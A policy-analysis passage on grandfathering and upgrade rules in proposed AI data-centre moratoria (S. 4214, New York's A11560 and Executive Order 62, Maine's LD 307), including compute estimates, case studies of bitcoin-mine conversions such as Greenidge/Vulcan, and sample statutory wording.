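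A later cut-off protects projects once officials judge their applications complete. A large project in New York usually reaches this stage only after the agency leading its environmental review has accepted a draft impact statement or decided that none is needed. This cut-off favours developers who have experienced consultants or happen to get a quick official. Protecting projects only once their permits are issued limits protection to those the state has already reviewed, but a developer can miss the date because the agency was slow.

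Exempting projects under construction protects the people with the most money at stake. The law then has to define construction, or owners will dig a trench just to qualify. Under the federal tax credits for wind and solar farms, construction long counted as started once the owner had either done significant physical work or spent 5% of the project's cost. For a $550 million data centre, 5% is $27.5 million, which hardly anyone would spend on a project they didn't mean to finish. The latest possible cut-off exempts only facilities that are already running, which benefits their owners alone and leaves half-finished buildings empty.

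### Three texts and their cut-offs

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4214 uses the last of these. From the day it became law, "construction or upgrading" of new or existing AI data centres "may not commence or proceed". The word "commence" alone would have let developers who had already broken ground carry on, but "proceed" would stop them too. There is no exception, even for putting a weatherproof roof on a half-built hall. The bill does not forbid operating a data centre, so existing sites could keep running.

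A11560 exempts large data centres "commencing construction" on or before its effective date, but doesn't define the phrase. It stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits, so a project that already had every state permit could also go ahead, even if no work had begun. The Business Council of New York State says the status of projects with only some of their permits is very unclear, though on the plain wording a project that still needs a state permit and hasn't begun construction would have to wait.

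Executive Order 62 exempts applications that the department had judged complete before 14 July 2026. DLA Piper points out that it does not exempt projects already under construction. Kosek and Lee note that the order does not mention permit renewals for such projects, but they warn owners to check, because the department could read the order more broadly than its text. Local permits continue as before.

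The table shows what would happen to a 60 MW AI site in New York that needs discretionary state permits.

| Stage on the cut-off date | S. 4214 | A11560 | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State application incomplete, no work begun | Stopped | Waits | Waits |
| State application complete, no work begun | Stopped | Waits | Goes ahead |
| Construction begun, one state application incomplete | Stopped | Goes ahead | Waits |
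| Construction begun, all permits issued | Stopped | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Running | Runs, without upgrades | Runs, with new duties later | Runs |

The two New York measures have opposite results in the second and third rows. A11560 is fairer to a developer who has poured concrete but still needs an air permit for the generators. The order is easier to apply because a dated letter establishes whether an application was complete.

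The order and the bill also differ in how much warning developers got. Hochul's order set the cut-off at the day she signed it, so nobody could rush to meet it. A11560 would take effect when she signed it, and the legislature passed it on 4 June, so developers have had six months to start digging. The order has stopped most projects above 50 MW from doing so, but not those between 20 and 50 MW. A legislature can prevent such a rush by setting the cut-off at the date a bill was introduced.

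A11560 has another gap that helps existing owners. In the New York State Senate's print of the bill, the permit halt doesn't apply to the "modification" of a permit already issued, and the exception has no size limit. An owner who could add 60 MW by changing an existing air permit would avoid the halt that a newcomer building the same 60 MW would face. The bill's rules on payments to host communities treat 20 MW of added load as a major expansion, and the drafters could have used the same test here.

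A11560 would apply some of its rules to existing sites. Foley & Lardner count more than 130 data centres already operating in New York. Those of 1 MW or more would have two years to meet efficiency goals once the state set them. The renewable-energy rules that start in 2030 cover every data centre of at least 5 MW, whatever its age (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). Grandfathering can therefore be partial, meaning an old site may keep running but must gradually meet the new standards.

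### The Maine veto

Maine's LD 307 failed because of one project, a $550 million data centre that JGT2 Redevelopment planned for its Androscoggin Mill in the town of Jay. The mill made up an estimated 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. According to Bangor Daily News' *Proposed Maine data-center ban would kill plans for an old paper mill* (2026), the operator Sentinel Data Centers had agreed to occupy a million square feet, and work was due to begin in July.

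Governor Mills vetoed LD 307 in April 2026 because its halt on permits did not exempt the Jay project. In a letter published by her office, she supported a moratorium and said she would have signed the bill with that exemption. She wrote that the project was under contract, had several permits and would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. It would also reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which she thought would avoid the harm to ratepayers that worried the bill's supporters. On the same day, she signed a separate law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives, according to her office.

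Two months later Sentinel withdrew and the project went on hold, according to Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored LD 307, said the project's benefits had seemed "overstated at best" (Maine Morning Star, *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out*, 2026). In July, O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (2026) reported on emails showing that a developer had solicited local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto.

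JGT2 revived the project in November by applying for new permits (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). Baxtel's *Sentinel*, a trade directory page, again lists Sentinel as a partner. A day after the news of the applications, governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay shouldn't be a data centre "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). JGT2 plans an open house for residents on 10 December, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*.

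### Should a law exempt a project by name?

There is a decent case for the exemption Mills wanted. The town had worked on the project for two years under the old rules and had few other offers after losing the mill. Naming the project also keeps the exemption narrow, whereas a looser general cut-off might let through several projects that nobody had thought about.

However, the legislature has to judge a single project largely on its developer's promises. The emails make the letters weaker evidence of how much support there was, though they don't prove that Jay's officials were insincere. A second developer with the same permits and a less persuasive story would have had to wait. Once one project gets an exemption, others will ask for one too. Maine's constitution also requires legislators to use general laws where practicable.

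Drafters also have to specify what the exemption covers. If LD 307 had exempted "the Jay project", it would have been unclear whether the exemption covered a new operator, a larger building or the plan that JGT2 revived in November after its partner left and returned.

None of the usual cut-offs was certain to save the project. The Portland Press Herald reported that the groundbreaking was tentatively set for July, so an exemption for projects already under construction would not have covered it. New York's test would have spared only applications that were already complete, and Baxtel's summary of the November filings includes an application for an air emissions licence. If that was the first such application, the project would also have failed New York's test in April.

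A general rule with an expiry date would probably have been better than either the bill or a named exemption. For example:

> This Act does not apply to a data centre that had a signed contract with an operator and at least one state permit on 1 April 2026, if construction begins by 1 October 2026.

By Mills's description, the Jay project would have met the first condition. It would then have lost the exemption in October because construction had not begun. Until then, the town could have pursued the project while the moratorium covered the rest of the state. The moratorium is not in force, and the data centre has not been built so far.

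### New chips in an old building

A cut-off decides which buildings a law leaves alone, but the owners of those buildings will go on buying equipment. Suppose a 100 MW site replaces all its chips after four years, and hardware efficiency has grown by 40% a year, the rate used earlier. At the same power it now has

1.4^4 ≈ 3.8 times the computing capacity.

If the site began with H100s, it held about 57,000 of them and would have needed about 128 days to match Grok 4's training compute, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. After the swap it needs 33 days. To get the same gain with the old chips, the owner would have had to add about 280 MW.

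Neither New York measure would normally affect the swap, because the building stays the same size and may need no new permit. S. 4214 bans "upgrading" but doesn't define the term, which could mean at least three things.

It could mean adding megawatts. Utilities can check this easily, and it protects the grid, but it permits the whole 3.8-fold gain.

Expansion could be defined as adding FLOP/s. The owner could still repair the site, and could install newer chips as long as enough old ones were removed. One rack of Rubin chips is about as fast as 636 H100s at 8-bit precision, so the owner would have to retire that many H100s to install one. The rack draws about 250 kW and the H100s drew about 890 kW, so the swap would also reduce the load on the grid. As with any limit in FLOP/s, the law would have to specify the number format.

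Finally, "upgrading" could mean any replacement or addition. This definition is the simplest to state and by far the harshest. If 5% of chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, the site would lose nearly a fifth of its capacity in four years, and the ban on upgrading would gradually shut it down. The ban would also stop owners from fitting quieter fans or cleaner generators, which the neighbours would presumably welcome.

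| Change at a 100 MW site | Banned if upgrading means more megawatts? | More FLOP/s? | Any replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace failed chips with identical ones | No | No | Yes |
| Replace all chips, same power, 3.8 times the speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace all chips, same speed, 26 MW | No | No | Yes |
| Add 10 MW of file storage with no AI chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Improve software so that chips spend less time waiting | No | No | No |

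"Upgrade" ordinarily means "make better," so a court would probably let an owner replace a broken chip with an identical one but forbid the full swap. That is close to the FLOP/s version. But a more efficient cooling system is also better, and a court would have no basis in the bill for treating it differently. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to restrain AI and protect electricity customers, so they could ban any increase in either megawatts or FLOP/s and expressly allow repairs. New York's sponsors need only the megawatt version.

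### Models that already exist

Laws on training compute have to deal with existing models rather than existing buildings. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released later had to comply from the start. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it has the 2027 deadline if it was on the European market that month. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cut-off.

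The later deadline raises the same problem as the chip swap, because a developer can keep improving an old model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further work by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The one-third test described earlier applies only to other companies that modify the model. For Grok 4, the test would be met at about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of further training. A company that can't find out or estimate the original training compute has to use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so this smaller figure may often apply.

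The one-third test thus defines what counts as upgrading a model. But the original developer could add more than a third to an old model's training compute and argue that it still had until 2027 to comply. This matters little in a law that will cover every model within eight months. In a permanent ban that exempted existing models, it would be a serious gap, and the drafter should cap further training by the original developer too.

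A training-compute limit needs much less grandfathering than a megawatt limit, because a developer can cut a training run short and still get a useful model. Suppose a ban at 10^26 FLOP takes effect on day 60 of a 90-day run planned for 1.2 × 10^26. The developer has used 8 × 10^25 and can legally continue until day 75. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and near the end they usually make smaller adjustments to its parameters so that the parameters settle. This developer could start making smaller adjustments early and finish with a model only slightly worse than planned. A data centre that is five-sixths built may be of no use to anyone.

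### Vested rights and takings

Under the American doctrine of vested rights, a developer who has gone far enough with a project may finish it under the old rules. The threshold differs between states, but most require a valid permit and substantial work or spending in good-faith reliance on it. New York's highest court applied this test in *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996) and let a developer go ahead who had begun work and spent more than $4 million before the town revoked its permit. Washington State protects developers much earlier, once they have filed a complete application for a building permit.

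A11560's cut-off is therefore close to what New York's courts might require anyway. Executive Order 62 does not revoke any permits, and a developer whose application is still incomplete would struggle to claim a vested right to approval.

State doctrines like these don't bind Congress. An owner whose project was stopped by S. 4214 would rely mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking. Unless it destroys all of a property's economic value, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the owner's loss, what the owner expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test.

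Stopping permitted construction is one of the stronger cases, since the owner has spent substantial money with the government's approval. But the site would normally keep some value, because the owner could redesign it as a warehouse or as an air-cooled data centre with racks below 20 kW and no AI use at scale. Selling the chips would be harder, because S. 4214 also bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws.

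The length of a ban also affects whether it counts as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that courts might be especially sceptical of any that lasted more than a year. New York's pause might end within about a year, but lawyers disagree about its length, and Davis Polk call it indefinite. S. 4214 has no end date. A successful claim would normally win compensation but leave the ban in place. Congress could therefore stop half-built sites if it was prepared to pay some of their owners, though exempting sites well under construction would cost less.

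### Does a freeze protect the largest owners?

Critics of a freeze can object that it shields the companies that already have the biggest sites from competition. Nobody could build a rival to Colossus 2, New Carlisle or Abilene, which together have about 3,100 MW of IT power. The owners could also charge higher rents as AI companies competed for a fixed supply of computing.

How serious this is depends heavily on the upgrade rule. If owners may replace their chips, four years of 40% annual gains at those three sites would add as much capacity as building another 8,800 MW with today's equipment, while newcomers could build nothing above the limit. That combination is the worst for competition and doesn't restrain AI very well. A ban on adding FLOP/s would hold the existing sites at their current capacity, so their owners would keep their lead but couldn't extend it.

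The largest companies would also lose the most from a national freeze in absolute terms. Microsoft could not finish expanding its Wisconsin site to 2,263 MW, and OpenAI could not build on its 10-gigawatt campus. Landlords with spare capacity would benefit most clearly, and they often aren't the companies that train models. The objection is weaker still in New York, because a developer can build in another state.

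A ban on large training runs gives existing developers a similar advantage. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, xAI could go on selling Grok 4, while a rival could not use as much compute to train a new model. But this advantage shrinks faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rival could match Grok 4 with just under 10^26 FLOP after about 18 months. Under a megawatt limit, owners of large buildings also benefit from better algorithms, so a newcomer confined to a small site doesn't catch up in the same way.

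Someone who thinks the next generation of models could be catastrophic would accept higher rents and a protected market to reduce that risk. A sponsor who also cares about competition could borrow from air pollution law. In areas with dirty air, the owner of a large new factory generally has to secure cuts in emissions from existing plants that more than offset what the factory will emit. A data centre law could similarly let a newcomer build 50 MW once another owner had retired 50 MW. The retiring owner would gain a windfall, which the legislature could reduce by charging a yearly fee on existing capacity.

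## How converted bitcoin mines would be classified

The owner of a bitcoin mine can turn it into an AI data centre without using more electricity or increasing the site's power capacity. The site's capacity for AI work rises from zero to a very large amount, but a law based on megawatts may treat the conversion as no change.

Owners convert mines partly because mining has become a poor business. Greenidge Generation, which mines bitcoin beside its own gas-fired power plant in Dresden, New York, renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July 2026. In the second quarter it spent about $114,000 to mine each bitcoin, which was worth about $70,000, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Mines also have land, substations and often grid connections, which AI developers can wait years to get. TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner moving into AI, told investors that "power is the gating factor".

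### What changes inside the building

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger. A machine wins by finding a number that gives a result below a set target when combined with the block's data and put through a fixed formula called a hash function. It can find one only by guessing. Vulcan's own machines each make about 150 trillion guesses a second, using chips that can do nothing else. Hashing needs only logic and whole-number arithmetic, so a mine's chips count as zero under any limit in FLOP/s.

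The owner therefore has to replace every machine. Mining machines exchange little data with each other, often need only fans for cooling and can stop at any moment without losing work. AI chips need a fast network, much heavier cooling and usually backup power. The owner can keep the land, the substation and sometimes the building.

The extra cooling leaves less power for computing. If a 107 MW mine has a PUE of 1.05, an assumed figure for a site cooled by fans, about 102 MW reaches its machines. After conversion, at the PUE of 1.25 used for the 20 MW example, about 86 MW reaches the computers. That is enough for about 61,000 H100s, which would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days with 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin chips using the same power would take about a week with 8-bit arithmetic.

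### Conversions in New York and Québec

TeraWulf has already converted part of its Lake Mariner mine in upstate New York. In December 2024 it leased more than 70 MW there to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42. The lease was for liquid-cooled servers that TeraWulf planned to deliver in stages by the third quarter of 2025. The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Signs 70 MW AI Hosting Lease to Diversify Bitcoin Mining* adds that the agreement allows for another 135 MW. The lease came well before Executive Order 62, New York's pause on permits for large data centres.

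TeraWulf's planned project in Lansing, New York, is clearly a new data centre, and it came too late to avoid the order. The company controls a retired coal plant there, with up to 400 MW, but The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the order had made the project's future uncertain.

A third company, Keel, plans to close three mines in Sherbrooke, Québec, and move their combined 96 MW to one new AI site. Keel Infrastructure (2026) announced in July that the city had approved a power agreement and a land purchase, but the province's energy ministry must still approve the transfer. The approval reclassifies the power from mining to AI use, according to Simply Wall St's *Does Keel Infrastructure (KEEL) Pivoting 96 MW From Bitcoin To AI*, and Keel did not ask for more megawatts. The company expects to complete the land purchase in early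 2027 (The Energy Mag's *Keel Advances 96 MW Quebec AI Data Center With Sherbrooke Approval*).

Zhitongcaijing's *New York freezes 50 megawatt licenses, blocking Bitcoin miners' path to AI* cites the Financial Times on the Keel plan and presents the plan as an example of what the New York order blocks. The order does not apply in Québec. If it did, it would probably stop the project, because moving the power from three mines that average 32 MW each into one building would create a 96 MW data centre, above the 50 MW limit.

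### Greenidge since 2021

Greenidge's private equity owner, Atlas Holdings, restarted the mothballed Dresden plant in 2017 and began mining there in 2019. The mine prompted New York's first moratorium on computing. In 2021 Anna Kelles, a first-term Assembly member from the area, proposed a three-year halt to energy-intensive mining (Mantius, 2021, *Crypto mining moratorium bill targets big energy users*). The legislature passed a two-year version in 2022, and Governor Hochul signed it that November.

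The law barred new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied bitcoin mines directly. It also barred permit renewals that would let the mines use more electricity. The ban did not apply to Greenidge because it was already running and had applied to renew its permit. When the bill passed, Greenidge had 19 MW of mining capacity and planned to reach 85 MW, according to Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations*.

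The law, which lapsed in 2024, covered only "proof-of-work" mining, the guessing method described above, so it would not have stopped a plant from switching to powering AI chips.

Greenidge announced its new name on 20 July 2026, six days after Hochul signed Executive Order 62. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the company was asking to draw another 200 MW from the grid. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation would not say whether the order applied, only that it had received no new applications about the "reported change of use". Hochul's office referred questions to the department, which doesn't seem to have answered publicly since.

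Misdary gives the mine's capacity as 107 MW, but that is essentially the capacity of the power plant, which Vulcan puts at about 106 MW. The mine uses much less. The company's mining and hosting across all its sites averaged 68 MW in the second quarter of 2025 and 19 MW a year later, when the Dresden plant was also offline for 35 days.

*Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) reported in August that the company had requested a total of 260 MW from the grid and had approval for 60 MW. Access to New York's grid was one of the main attractions for its new investors. If the whole plan went ahead, the site would change from a net seller of electricity to a net buyer.

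The latest plan is much smaller. In a filing on 16 November, Vulcan described a possible 14 MW AI facility at Dresden, made of modular units that would replace existing equipment. *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026) reports that the company has made no binding commitment to build it and still needs customers, financing and approvals.

Vulcan is also removing most of the mining machines at Dresden. On 3 December it settled a dispute with a customer and agreed to remove the customer's 17,090 machines, with a target date of 29 January 2027 (Basis Desk's *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026)). Based on the efficiency figures in its August filing, Vulcan's own machines there would then draw only about 13 MW, leaving plenty of spare power for AI chips.

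### Does New York's order apply to Greenidge?

The order covers sites that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery. Bitcoin mining is none of these in the ordinary sense. But Vulcan reports its income from other people's mining machines as "datacenter hosting", and Vulcan Infrastructure and Power's *Locations* says the plant powers "a modern data center". A regulator could reasonably hold the company to its own description. Renting out AI chips is cloud computing, so the order would cover a large enough site converted to that use.

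The order also pauses only applications for "construction or expansion". Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) uses the same two words, and Randolph's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (2026) describes the order as covering "proposed facilities". Replacing the machines at a running site while keeping its power the same is not clearly construction or expansion.

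If the mine was already a data centre, filling it with AI chips doesn't create a new one, and with no added megawatts it is hard to call the change an expansion. If it wasn't, the conversion creates one. Vulcan therefore does better if the state agrees that mines are data centres.

Lisa Perfetto, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Misdary that there isn't much difference between mining and running a data centre. She meant that both do similar harm, but her point could help the company in a dispute over the order.

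| Project at Dresden | If the mine already counts as a data centre | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Replace equipment with a 14 MW AI facility | No added power, so probably allowed | New data centre below 50 MW, so allowed |
| Convert all 107 MW | No added power, so probably allowed | New data centre above 50 MW, so probably paused |
| Draw 200 MW more from the grid for AI | Expansion, so paused | New data centre above 50 MW, so paused |

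The rows marked "paused" assume that the project needs a discretionary state permit. Backup diesel generators are the most likely reason to need one, but a site with its own power plant and a grid connection may need fewer generators than most sites. The order probably doesn't cover the 14 MW project on either reading.

It could still do a lot of AI work. On the earlier assumptions, 14 MW of Rubin chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 52 days, almost as quickly as 107 MW of H100s using 16-bit arithmetic.

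### The other rules, before and after conversion

S. 4214, the federal bill, would cover some mines that run no AI. It defines a facility above 20 MW as an AI data centre if it uses liquid cooling or 20 kW per rack. Many mines cool their machines by submerging them in fluid, and a 107 MW mine that does this would count as an AI data centre today. Its owner could keep running it, but the bill's ban on "upgrading" might prevent the owner from buying newer bitcoin machines, without restraining AI.

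An air-cooled mine is harder to classify. Vulcan's machines draw about 3.2 kW each, so seven on one rack would exceed 20 kW. But mines often keep their machines on open shelves, and the owner could argue that a shelf of mining machines is not a "server rack". The owner might win, because "server" usually means a general-purpose computer.

Vulcan owns 200 water-cooled Bitmain S19 Hydro machines, but its list doesn't separate the machines in New York from those in North Dakota. If even a few of these liquid-cooled machines are at Dresden, a literal reading of S. 4214 might already cover the site. A court might hesitate, though, to classify it based on 3% of the company's machines.

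Once the owner of an air-cooled mine starts installing liquid-cooled AI racks, the site meets the cooling test. The owner might argue that installing the first rack was not "construction", but each later rack would upgrade an existing AI data centre. The bill would therefore probably stop a full conversion. If the whole site's capacity counts, the bill would probably also stop Vulcan's 14 MW project, because the site is well above 20 MW.

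A11560, the New York bill awaiting Hochul's decision, would probably cover a mine before and after conversion, because its list of uses includes data processing. But its one-year halt applies to new permits, so a conversion under existing permits could go ahead. The 14 MW project would be too small for the halt if the state measured it separately. It would still come under the bill's renewable-energy rules because it exceeds 5 MW, and those rules would be difficult for a site that runs on gas.

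A training-compute limit doesn't apply to the mine or to the conversion, only to a developer who later trains a large enough model there.

A limit on installed computing capacity would apply once the AI chips arrived. With H100s, the 107 MW site would have a peak speed of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, just above the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic would be 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below the threshold.

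| Rule | 107 MW air-cooled mine | 107 MW immersion-cooled mine | Either mine after conversion to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Unclear, depending on what counts as a server rack | Covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 62 | Unclear | Unclear | Covered as a service, but the conversion may not be "construction or expansion" |
| A11560 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP rule | Not covered | Not covered | Applies only if someone trains a model that large |
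| 10^20 FLOP/s limit | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in 8-bit arithmetic with H100s |

### Does a conversion add to the load on the grid?

Owners argue that a conversion reuses industrial land and an existing power supply. TeraWulf described its model to investors as "Brownfield, power-backed, scalable", where "brownfield" means previously used industrial land. Keel's plan supports the argument well because it adds no megawatts to Sherbrooke's total. Greenidge's larger plan does not, because the company wants up to 260 MW from the grid for a site that now generates its own power.

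Opponents reply that a megawatt of AI load strains the grid more than a megawatt of mining. A mine can shut down when electricity is scarce. Vulcan says it sent 99% of the Dresden plant's output to the grid during a heat wave in June 2025, which was about 105 MW if the plant was running at full power. An AI data centre using the same 105 MW around the clock would leave the grid without that supply when it was most needed, even though the site's power capacity had not changed.

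An AI company would be reluctant to shut down because computing brings in far more per megawatt-hour than mining does. In the second quarter of 2026, Vulcan's own mining brought in $52 for each megawatt-hour it used. A converted site with H100s rented at $2 an hour, the price used earlier, would bring in about $1,140. A miner should sell its electricity rather than use it whenever the grid pays more than about $52 per megawatt-hour, but an AI company would keep computing at almost any ordinary price. Some training runs could pause, but somebody would have to pay for the idle chips.

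Perfetto also expects conversions to increase the need for generation, and therefore emissions. Vulcan says that its power plant's operations would not change and that it would keep to an agreement with the state to cut emissions. Operations may stay the same with a 14 MW facility, but that is harder to believe if 107 MW of constant load replaces a mine that often shuts down.

### Three ways to write the rule

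A legislature could make the change of use itself the trigger:

> Replacing more than 10 MW of computing equipment with equipment for a different kind of computing counts as building a new data centre.

This would cover Vulcan's 14 MW project and a full conversion, if the law's size limit were low enough. The City of Sherbrooke's approval of Keel's plan shows that officials can review a change in purpose even when the total power stays the same. But the drafter would have to define a "kind of computing", or a bank that replaced storage servers with AI servers might need the same approval as a mine. The law would also have to count successive replacements together, since otherwise an owner could stay under the limit by converting 9 MW at a time.

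A second approach ignores the site's history and looks only at its chips:

> A site becomes an AI data centre when its chips have a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

A bitcoin mine counts as having zero computing capacity under this limit, however it cools its machines. An owner converting a mine would exceed the limit by installing the eighth Rubin rack, when the racks and their cooling would draw about 2.5 MW. A 14 MW facility of Rubin chips would reach about 5.5 × 10^19 operations per second, so this limit would cover it, while the 10^20 limit in Biden's order would not. This is the best of the three limits for a sponsor who wants to restrain AI, but it doesn't address a mine's effect on the grid.

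The third approach is a single definition:

> A data centre is any facility with at least 20 MW of power capacity for computing, including cryptocurrency mining.

Owners could no longer benefit from renaming a site, and nobody would have to decide whether mining is a form of cloud computing. Bill Roege, president of the group that held the webinar, prefers the opposite approach. He called the term data centre "not really adequate" because it covers facilities that make very different demands on a community.

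His objection matters most for conversions. If a law with the single definition exempted existing data centres, it would exempt every running mine, and the owners could then fill those mines with AI chips at the same power. A sponsor worried about the grid could prevent this by adding a clause on interruptible load:

> Replacing load that the grid operator can switch off on request with load that it cannot counts as an expansion.

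If the whole Dresden mine was interruptible, converting it to constant AI use would count as an expansion of 107 MW. An owner who agreed to switch off the AI chips during heat waves could convert the site without triggering the clause. The state could check that promise against the site's meter readings.
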